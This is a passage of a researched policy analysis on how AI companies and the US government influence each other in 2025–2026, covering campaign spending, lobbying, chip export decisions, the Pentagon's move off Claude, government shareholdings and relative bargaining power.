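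The two networks opposed each other directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had written New York's AI law as a state legislator. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost, so the race is poor evidence that the bigger budget decides an election, though it may still have frightened other legislators. The race also led Brockman, OpenAI's president, to withdraw a further $25 million he had planned to give Leading the Future, because the company's employees objected so strongly.

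Other large donors fared worse. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, nearly four times as much as the two networks together. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he spent about $224 million of his own money on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Two committees linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points.

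A donor can also back a winning candidate and get little in return. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects legislators to fear those voters more than they fear AI donors, though he works for a progressive advocacy group and may be hoping for that result. But even when voters are against them, donors with a few well-placed allies can block a federal bill much more easily than they can pass one, because a bill has to get through both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive a possible veto.

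### Lobbying

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying spending every quarter. The figures below for early 2026 come from Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. For the third quarter, Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other companies' figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

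| Company | January to March 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.53 million |

Alphabet spent $4.1 million on lobbying in the first quarter, and Microsoft spent $2.6 million. Together with the four companies in the table, they employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

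Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record for lobbying spending in the third quarter. Their reported spending adds up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog POGO, puts the total at about $7.5 million, up 61% on a year earlier. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law, and the other two use the one in lobbying law. This makes the companies harder to compare but doesn't explain why the same three filings would add up to more, so the lower total is safer to use.

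These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $17 billion, so it spent about $1 of every $8,000 in revenue on federal lobbying. It could multiply its lobbying budget by ten without much trouble, and presumably would if it expected that to get much better results.

Companies also lobby on many subjects at once. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Anthropic's subjects for the third quarter included children's online safety, chip exports and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's included copyright and permission for competitors to share information without breaking antitrust law. The filings don't show how much a company spent on each subject or which side it took.

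Richard Hall, a political scientist, and Alan Deardorff, an economist, argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than changing anyone's mind. They do research and draft text that a small congressional staff has no time for. If that's right, lobbying affects which bills friendly legislators work on, and how well prepared those legislators are, more than it affects how opponents vote.

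### Staff, access and expertise

People who move between government and industry bring their contacts with them. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by about 24%. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so clients had evidently been paying for their connection to the senator.

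People in AI have moved between industry and government in both directions. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders fund Leading the Future, and became a White House adviser on AI in 2025. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House, joined Anthropic. Such moves don't prove that anyone did a former or future employer a favour. A former investor may sincerely dislike regulation, and a company that hires a former official may only want to understand how government works.

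Political donors find it easier to get meetings with senior officials in congressional offices. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, published in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters who had all given money to campaigns. It told only some of the offices that the supporters were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if their office had been told. The experiment did not test whether donors then got the policies they wanted.

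The heads of AI and chip companies can speak directly to the president and senior officials. Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary the day before the June order against Anthropic, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia could phone the president. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Congressman Gregory Meeks has pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before the government approved a chip sale that Nvidia wanted. The timing is consistent with an exchange of favours, but nobody has shown that there was one.

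Officials also need technical advice, and few people outside the developers know how frontier models behave. A company can therefore influence a rule by explaining what is feasible. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. The final Act does not classify all such systems as high-risk. Influence through expertise is hard to judge here, because OpenAI may have persuaded somebody or its argument may just have been a good one, since a general-purpose model has many harmless uses.

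Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the control of information. The interviews help identify where to look for industry influence, especially since agenda-setting leaves little trace in lobbying records. But they record the beliefs of a small group of people in the field, many of whom might have read the same news stories.

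### Research on who gets their way

*Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), is the best-known attempt to measure influence over many decisions at once. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy. From the answers they estimated support among people on middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, whom they called affluent. They then worked out which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against each change, and checked whether the government made it within four years.

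Looked at separately, each group's preferences predicted policy. Gilens and Page then put all three into one statistical model, to estimate the effect of each while holding the other two constant. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of support changed the chance of adoption by about:

- 3 percentage points for average citizens, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero
- 76 points for the affluent
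- 56 points for interest groups

Critics found several weaknesses in this finding, which newspapers reported as proof that the United States is an oligarchy. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that average and affluent people mostly want the same things (their preferences have a correlation of 0.78), which makes their influence hard to separate in the model. When Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had influence, the method badly underestimated it. The model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

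*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) compares how often affluent and middle-income people got the policies they wanted. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the affluent got what they wanted 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%.

Gilens and Page replied that win rates don't measure influence. An average citizen who agrees with the affluent often wins without having any effect, which they called democracy by coincidence. Counting majorities also treats a narrow disagreement like a wide one. Their distinction between winning and causing the win is sound, and it applies equally to a firm that gets the decision it wanted. But it doesn't solve the statistical problem that Bashir found. His criticism applies less to the evidence for the power of organised groups, because those groups' positions had almost no correlation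 with what average citizens wanted.

The study is only indirectly relevant to AI, because the affluent people it covered were well-paid professionals, not billionaires, and its data end eight years before super PACs existed.

*Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), found that the side with more money won only slightly more often than chance. The group sampled 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington, interviewed over 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for up to four years. In most cases, nothing changed. Baumgartner's group thought money appeared to have little effect partly because past lobbying had already shaped existing policy, so richer groups had often won before the study began. That matters less for AI, where there was hardly any existing policy to defend in 2023, although having no policy is also a status quo that suits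 a firm opposed to regulation.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues that companies lose much of their political advantage once a politician can win or lose votes over an issue. He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated corporate takeovers. Voters took little notice of these technical rules, so politicians relied on managers' expertise, and managers usually got what they wanted. Managers did worse over executive pay, which made headlines and angered voters.

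If Culpepper is right, AI firms should do best on technical questions, such as which chips need an export licence, and worst on data centres and jobs. They should also do worse in late 2026 than in 2025, because AI became an election issue in between. In an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

### Five decisions

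The table applies the test to five decisions from 2025 and 2026.

| Decision | What firms wanted | What opponents wanted | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Nvidia: withdrawal. Anthropic: a stricter version | Officials worried about China: worldwide licensing of chips | Withdrawn; Nvidia won | A new president undoing his predecessor's rule; complaints from friendly governments |
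| H200 chip sales to China, December 2025 | Nvidia: permission to sell | Two cabinet members, many in Congress and Anthropic: tighter limits | Approved; Nvidia won | Trump's wish for good relations with China; a 25% share of revenue for the government |
| Chip controls in the defence bill, December 2026 | Nvidia: no new limits | Senators from both parties: a ban on selling better chips to China, and tracking | Leaders agreed to include them; Nvidia losing | A scandal at Nvidia; the midterm results |
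| Federal override of state AI laws, 2025–26 | Leading the Future's donors: one national standard | State politicians, privacy and safety groups: state laws stay | No federal statute; firms have mostly lost | Many Republicans' belief in states' rights |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for government guardrails; others preferred self-regulation | Some Democrats and campaigners: binding rules | Voluntary commitments | Trump's own dislike of regulation |

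The AI Diffusion Rule was a Biden-era plan to require licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), it would also have put model weights under export control for the first time. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The official reason, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), was that the rule would have stifled American innovation.

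Nvidia had publicly attacked the rule since January. But Poland and Switzerland had also complained about limits on their imports, and Trump was in the Gulf that week promoting deals that would send large numbers of chips there. He would probably have withdrawn the rule without pressure from Nvidia, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of the company's influence.

The H200 decision is much better evidence, because the government was apparently preparing to do the opposite. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spent months devising tighter export controls and thought the president agreed. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce* reports that Huang then phoned Trump to recommend the sales, and straight after the call the White House sent word to drop the plans.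 The officials who describe this had lost the argument and may exaggerate the importance of one call. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also seen merit in keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

Huang's victory has been worth less than it seemed. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

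Nvidia's fights over the annual defence bill in 2025 and 2026 make a useful comparison because the company and the type of bill were the same. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, tried to include the Gain AI Act, which would have required Nvidia to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the measure with help from the White House, and congressional leaders dropped it. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists, according to Eastland. In 2026 Nvidia was spending more on lobbying per quarter than ever before, but leaders of both parties agreed to include three tougher measures. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

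Public attention changed a great deal in between. In late October 2026 The New York Times reported on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that officials suspected of smuggling chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. On 3 December he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, whose Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that the country's security had been "jeopardized" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

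This is close to what Culpepper would predict, but other factors may also explain it. The scandal damaged Nvidia's reputation as well as drawing attention to chips, and Trump already opposed selling Blackwell chips to China. The White House has also signalled support for some of the new measures, whereas in 2025 it took Nvidia's side. Companies still won a concession in the drafting that few voters will have noticed. One of the three bills would have barred firms such as ASML from servicing certain machines in China, but now lets them apply for American permission.

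The AI industry has tried several ways to block state AI laws and has failed in Congress each time. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The Democrat is now rewriting the draft so that stricter state laws would survive. A broad override is far less likely under the new Congress, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026).

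Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, makes the reasonable argument that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on small companies. A legislator could agree without being influenced by money, but almost no senator voted for the industry's position.

Companies did better when they didn't need Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version lacks "many important safety and testing requirements". Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies*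 (2026) points out that the executive order remains in force after the midterms because Trump issued it on his own authority.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 looks at first like a plain victory for the industry. Trump signed the one-page document with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. It commits each company to four measures, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026):

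- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they should apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters, "They're going to police themselves" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026)). Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each grading only its own.

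But Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had been asking for government guardrails. If they meant it, the accord gave two of the leading developers less regulation than they wanted. Executives can safely ask for rules they don't expect to get, but Anthropic has put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates who want such rules, which makes its request more credible. The simplest explanation of the accord is that Trump dislikes regulating AI and believes regulation would help China. Companies may have helped to form that belief over the years, but the signing isn't evidence that they did.

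Official scrutiny also continued after the accord. By late October the Federal Trade Commission had sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas asking about security incidents and privacy. The accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the new Congress could try, though Trump could veto any bill it passed.

Anthropic has also lost decisions. It could not prevent the June order, despite its valuation and access to senior officials, and the Pentagon still excludes it from military work. In both cases, executive officials used existing laws. A company with enough allies in Congress can probably keep a new law such as the AI Kill Switch Act from passing, but those allies are much less help against a letter that one department can send quickly.

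### When AI firms oppose one another

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation had substantial funding in the midterms. Public First reported spending more than $63 million, and the known total for Leading the Future is at least $54 million. In the Bores race, money from an AI developer paid for one side and money from another developer's president paid for the other. These figures don't support the claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, made to POGO.

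The companies disagree about chips too. Nvidia wants to sell to China, while Anthropic has lobbied for stricter export controls. On such questions their efforts partly cancel out, and an official who wants to resist one company can get support and technical advice from another. But every frontier developer needs more data centres and a great deal of electricity, so none has much reason to pay for a campaign against a new site. That opposition comes from residents, and it was quite effective in 2026, when forty-three cities voted to restrict data-centre development.

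A company that asks for regulation may expect to benefit from it. Export controls weaken Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, and a large company can afford safety tests more easily than a start-up can. David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. The accusation is hard to prove or disprove because the same policy could serve both safety and profit. Sacks also opposed the policies Anthropic wanted, which gave him a reason to make the accusation.

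Influence can therefore make a government act more forcefully as well as less. Microsoft and Amazon supported the Gain AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese customers for Nvidia's chips. In Colorado, the Justice Department sided with xAI against the state government. The June order against Anthropic followed a report from Amazon, a competitor, though Amazon may not have intended that outcome.

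A test that counts only weakened rules would miss these cases. It would treat the June order as a defeat for industry, even though a rival of Anthropic might have seen it as an opportunity. An official who shuts down one developer may be protecting the public or helping a competitor, and the order could have the same wording either way. Outsiders can more easily tell which if the government publishes its evidence, which the Commerce Department did not do in June, and applies the same standard to every developer's models.

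The government also influences the companies. After Huang resigned, Nvidia's board said it didn't intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reconsider, and they changed their minds within a week. Huang may still be able to phone the president, but he now owes Trump his job, which makes it harder for Nvidia to refuse Trump's requests.

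## Judging how far governments depend on the firms

An official may decide not to use a power against a firm even if the firm hasn't lobbied, donated money or offered the official a job. Using the power might slow the economy, weaken the armed forces or help a rival country, and voters might blame the official. Stricter lobbying laws wouldn't remove this reluctance, because it comes from the government's own interests.

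### Lindblom's argument

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, gave the classic version of this argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to hire. A government can forbid firms to do things, but it generally can't order them to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. If firms invest less, people lose jobs and income and may vote the government out. Officials know this and look after business before anyone asks them to. Lindblom called the result the "privileged position" of business.

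Firms can have this power over governments without conspiring. In a 1982 essay, Lindblom compared the market to a prison because firms that cut jobs after a tax rise punish the politicians responsible, whether they mean to or not. Earlier writers such as C. Wright Mills had explained the power of business by showing that the same people held top positions in companies and government. A review in The New York Review of Books pointed out that business also gets its way where different people hold those positions, which Lindblom's argument can explain. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies that argument to Brandenburg in Germany, where a social democratic government dealt with Elon Musk over Tesla's car factory. Brandenburg let Tesla start building on provisional permits in 2020, about two years before final approval.

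David Vogel made the main objection to Lindblom in *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987). He thought Lindblom exaggerated how much the economy depends on firms' investment decisions and underestimated politicians' ability to influence those decisions. He added that business people, like other people, want something in return for doing their part. Vogel accepted that corporations have considerable political power, but thought ordinary competition between interest groups could account for it.

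AI developers also compete with one another, which weakens any single firm's threat to stop investing. A developer that cancelled its data centres to punish a government would leave chips and customers to its rivals. The whole industry might still invest less if it expected lower profits.

### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for the US military's classified networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). It was also used in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for sorting intelligence. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which cites the BBC, describes analysts using Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets.

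On 27 February 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to remove Claude within six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces used Claude in that war. In March Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff put off the change because they expected the dispute to end. Others went back to searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

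The Pentagon missed its end-of-August deadline and was still using Claude for research and intelligence about a month later. In October it confirmed that it had stopped, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The move took about seven months, well under Saunders's estimate. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) describes the migration as fast-tracked, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

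The Pentagon's dependence on Claude delayed the ban but didn't prevent it, even with a war about to start. Anthropic couldn't have threatened to cut the military off immediately, because it can't switch off copies it has already delivered. It could have withheld new versions. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, notes that a model on local machines falls behind without the developer's updates, but that would probably take months to matter.

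The Pentagon still depends on commercial developers as a group. If Google, OpenAI and xAI had all insisted on the same restrictions as Anthropic, Hegseth would have had no comparable American supplier without them and might have had to accept them.

### Growth and the stock market

Economists disagree widely about how much AI investment adds to American growth. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that it contributed about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The research firm Capital Economics estimates roughly 0.3 points for 2025, CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* reports. Goldman Sachs's economists think it made "basically zero" difference that year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

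Much of the disagreement is about imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract goods made abroad. About three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre is computer equipment, much of it from Asia. If a company spent $100 on a data centre and imported all of that equipment, American GDP would rise by only about $25. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added.

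A government that slowed data centre construction would reduce output by less than the fall in spending, because imports would fall too. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take only about 0.1% off growth.

A fall in share prices could do more damage. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics estimates that rising shares are adding about 0.5% to growth this year, because richer Americans spend more as their investments gain value. If the S&P 500 index fell by 20%, he expects that boost to become a 0.5% drag, a total loss of about 1% of GDP. With American GDP at $31 trillion a year:

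$31 trillion × 1% ÷ 12 ≈ $26 billion a month

Brown describes this as a sharp slowdown, not a recession. It would still be large enough to worry any president.

Officials act on their beliefs about the economy, which may be wrong. The Spokesman-Review reports that President Trump and his advisers took the high estimates of AI's economic contribution as a reason not to impede AI with regulation. They may have preferred the estimates that suited them. But if they believed the estimates, a wrong one could deter them from regulating as much as a correct one.

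Lindblom's argument also assumes that voters will punish a government that drives investment away. AI was unpopular with voters in November 2026, so a politician might gain votes by restraining AI firms, at least until share prices fell.

### What government testers can find out

Because the American review of frontier models is voluntary, government testers can examine a model before its release only if the developer gives them access. They may also need a version without safeguards, an explanation of how the developer trained it, and enough compute to run their tests. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that OpenAI and Meta had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

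Governments also rely on developers for resources, such as the compute that Anthropic promised in June for the government's testing. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company AMD are putting more than $1 billion into the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, while the government cuts its own research budgets (*OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа*, 2026). The government was expected to add $100 million.

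A computing platform linked to the programme plans a service for testing models before government agencies adopt them. Each agency would have its own confidential criteria, making it harder for developers to train a model to give the expected answers. But the developers would still decide whether to deploy the model.

Testers who need a firm's permission have a reason not to annoy it. But officials who can't check a developer's assurances may assume the worst, as some may have done before the June order, and become more willing to use their powers. They also have other sources of information, including competitors and, once a model is on sale, anyone who can use it. They depend most on the developer for information about models it hasn't released.

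### Fear of falling behind China

In September 2026 Trump rejected calls to slow AI development and pointed to competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had backed proposals to pace development deliberately, so lobbying by those two companies can't explain his refusal. Other firms wanted faster progress and may have encouraged him to refuse.

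How much an order would help China depends on how long it lasts and how many firms it covers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14% were in China. The June order kept two models offline for less than three weeks, which is short compared with the American lead of several months, and the other American developers kept working. If officials stopped every American developer for a year, Chinese developers might well catch up. Concern about China is therefore a much stronger argument against a long, general pause than against an order to one firm.

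Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that governments face more pressure to neglect safety in a close race and have more room for oversight with a clear lead. If that's right, the United States can be more cautious than Trump's remark implies.

Rivalry can also lead a government to take more control. The Hindustan Times column *AI wars* says that if developers build superintelligence, Washington may insist on monopolising it for safety and geopolitical reasons. The investors who funded the work would then lose much of their reward.

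### What the firms need from governments

Developers need permits, electricity and chips, and officials can delay all three. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre, which is large but too small for frontier training. They estimate that an American site of that size would be worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would reduce that by about $550 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled and $338 million if the site lost typical state tax incentives. A local official who can speed up or slow down a grid connection may therefore have more influence over a firm than one who can only offer a subsidy.

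Firms also need investors to stay confident. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year:

$895 billion ÷ $68 billion ≈ 13 years of revenue

The commitments run over many years, and Anthropic's revenue has been growing fast. But a complete shutdown would cost it about $5.7 billion in revenue each month, and it would still have to make many of its payments to suppliers. The June order was a mild test because Anthropic kept selling its other models. In a longer shutdown, Anthropic's lenders and shareholders might refuse to provide more money well before it ran out of cash.

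The same commitments make other companies depend on Anthropic. If it failed, Amazon and Google would lose much of the spending it has promised them. Officials who wanted to keep Anthropic closed for a year would also have to consider the harm to its suppliers and their shareholders.

### Government shareholdings

The US government has announced 43 deals involving shares, or rights to buy them, since Trump's second term began in January 2025. They total about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Its biggest chip investment is in Intel, and how the government acquired that stake supports Vogel's point that politicians can influence business decisions.

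Intel needed cash in the summer of 2025. The Biden administration had awarded it up to $7.9 billion for chip factories, but it had received only $2.2 billion. On 7 August Trump demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan met Trump four days later and kept his job. On 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief that the government wanted shares in return for the money. The lawyer said Intel shouldn't make "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to board minutes quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). He also said he couldn't predict the consequences of refusing. Intel signed on 22 August. A shareholder is now suing over the deal, which Intel and the Commerce Department defend as lawful.

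The agreement gives the government a 9.9% stake in Intel but little control. In a statement quoted by OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), Intel describes the holding as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. The government must generally vote as the board recommends, though Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* lists exceptions for votes that could endanger the funding agreement or Intel's relationship with Washington. The government can also buy about 241 million more shares at $20 each if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business, and this discourages Intel from selling the business.

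Trump had put Tan's job in doubt before the government owned any Intel shares. The government's influence came from subsidies it hadn't yet paid and from fear of what it might do next. Officials also had no seat on Nvidia's board when they pressed the company to reinstate Huang.

Owning shares gives a government a reason to protect a company. The US government's stake in Intel fell in value from $61.7 billion at the end of June 2026 to $27.1 billion on 1 December, counting some shares that Intel has set aside but not yet handed over. Critics can now describe each fall in Intel's share price as a loss of public money. When the government took the stake, Hindustan Times' *Inside Intel's Tricky Dance With Trump* predicted that Trump would probably have to find more ways to help Intel, because he wouldn't want it to fail while he was president. Some analysts also wondered whether other companies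 would order Intel's chips to please him.

OpenAI might get similar protection from the 5% stake it has reportedly discussed giving the government. Under the proposal, other leading American AI companies would also contribute 5%, and the shares would go into a fund like Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and pays residents a dividend. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) valued the OpenAI stake at about $42.6 billion and noted that a deal might need an act of Congress. When TIME later asked Trump whether the government would invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might". A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

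The money at stake would be small for a government. OpenAI has since sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. If an order to shut down a model cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, the government would lose $14 billion on paper, about 0.3% of its annual revenue. The entire stake would be worth about $200 per American.

The political effect could be larger, because a president who had promised people a share of AI's profits would have to explain why he was reducing those profits. Kalash thinks a small public stake might cost a firm less than harsh regulation or a competition case, and calls it a possible form of "political insurance". A 5% stake on the terms Intel got would probably protect OpenAI more than it would help officials control it.

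### Comparing what each side would lose

Estimating what each side would lose in a month, and whether it could find a substitute, helps show which side depends more on the other in a particular conflict. The estimates in this table are rough.

| Conflict | Firms' monthly loss | Firms' substitute | Government's monthly loss | Government's substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States stops all Anthropic's models | About $5.7 billion in revenue | None soon; moving abroad takes years | Some tax revenue; disruption for Claude's users | Other American developers |
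| United States stops every frontier developer | Nearly all income from frontier models | None soon | About $26 billion in output, if shares fell 20% | Older and open-weight models |
| Small state closes a foreign firm's 100-megawatt site | Nearly $200 million in revenue | Other sites with free capacity | Perhaps $30 million in electricity sales and tax | Another operator, if it can get chips |

The United States could hold out much longer than Anthropic could. Most of Claude's users could switch to another American model, though the Pentagon's experience suggests that some would need months. If officials stopped every frontier developer, users would have no American substitute of the same quality, and the harm would reach people who had never used AI. The government's dependence on these firms therefore limits its power to stop frontier AI altogether much more than its power to choose which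 firm runs it.

These losses fall on the country, and the officials who make the decisions may weigh them very differently. A president near the end of a term may ignore a slowdown that would alarm a senator facing re-election. A firm's managers may also give in before the firm's losses become serious if they expect investors to panic.

The direct costs look manageable for the small state. In the model's baseline for the United States, electricity costs less than 5% of a data centre's revenue, so the local power company would lose under $10 million a month. If the state also collected a tenth of the revenue in tax, a generous assumption, it would lose another $20 million. The firm would lose several times as much, but a company the size of Microsoft or Amazon could bear a loss of $200 million a month for a long time.

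The wider consequences favour the firm. It could stop selling its AI services in the country, and hospitals and businesses there might not find an equally good replacement. Companies can partly protect themselves by using Chinese open-weight models, which some large American firms already use to save money, according to Hindustan Times. Other foreign investors might stay away. If Washington sided with the firm, it could also withhold replacement chips.

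Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or group of countries with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could do real harm by threatening to take it offline, much as oil exporters can by cutting production. One 100-megawatt site has well under 1% of the world's AI compute, so a small state would need many more sites or several allies.

A small state's bargaining position also changes over time. Before construction, a firm can choose another country, unless this one can offer power much sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany, so the Emirates can ask for more in return. Once the firm has built, its money is tied up in the country, and the government can demand higher taxes or more inspections. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this shift the "obsolescing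 bargain", with mines and oil wells in mind. A mine stays valuable for decades, but data-centre operators replace their chips every three to six years. At each replacement the firm can send the new chips to another country, so a host that has treated it badly may be left with only the old ones.

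## How the balance could change if AGI arrived

Every test of government power over AI in 2026 took place while several developers had models of similar quality. Hegseth could drop Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models that could do much the same work. These tests are a good guide to the future only if the leading developers' models remain similar in quality, and some researchers expect AGI to widen the gap between developers.

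### How a small lead could become a large one

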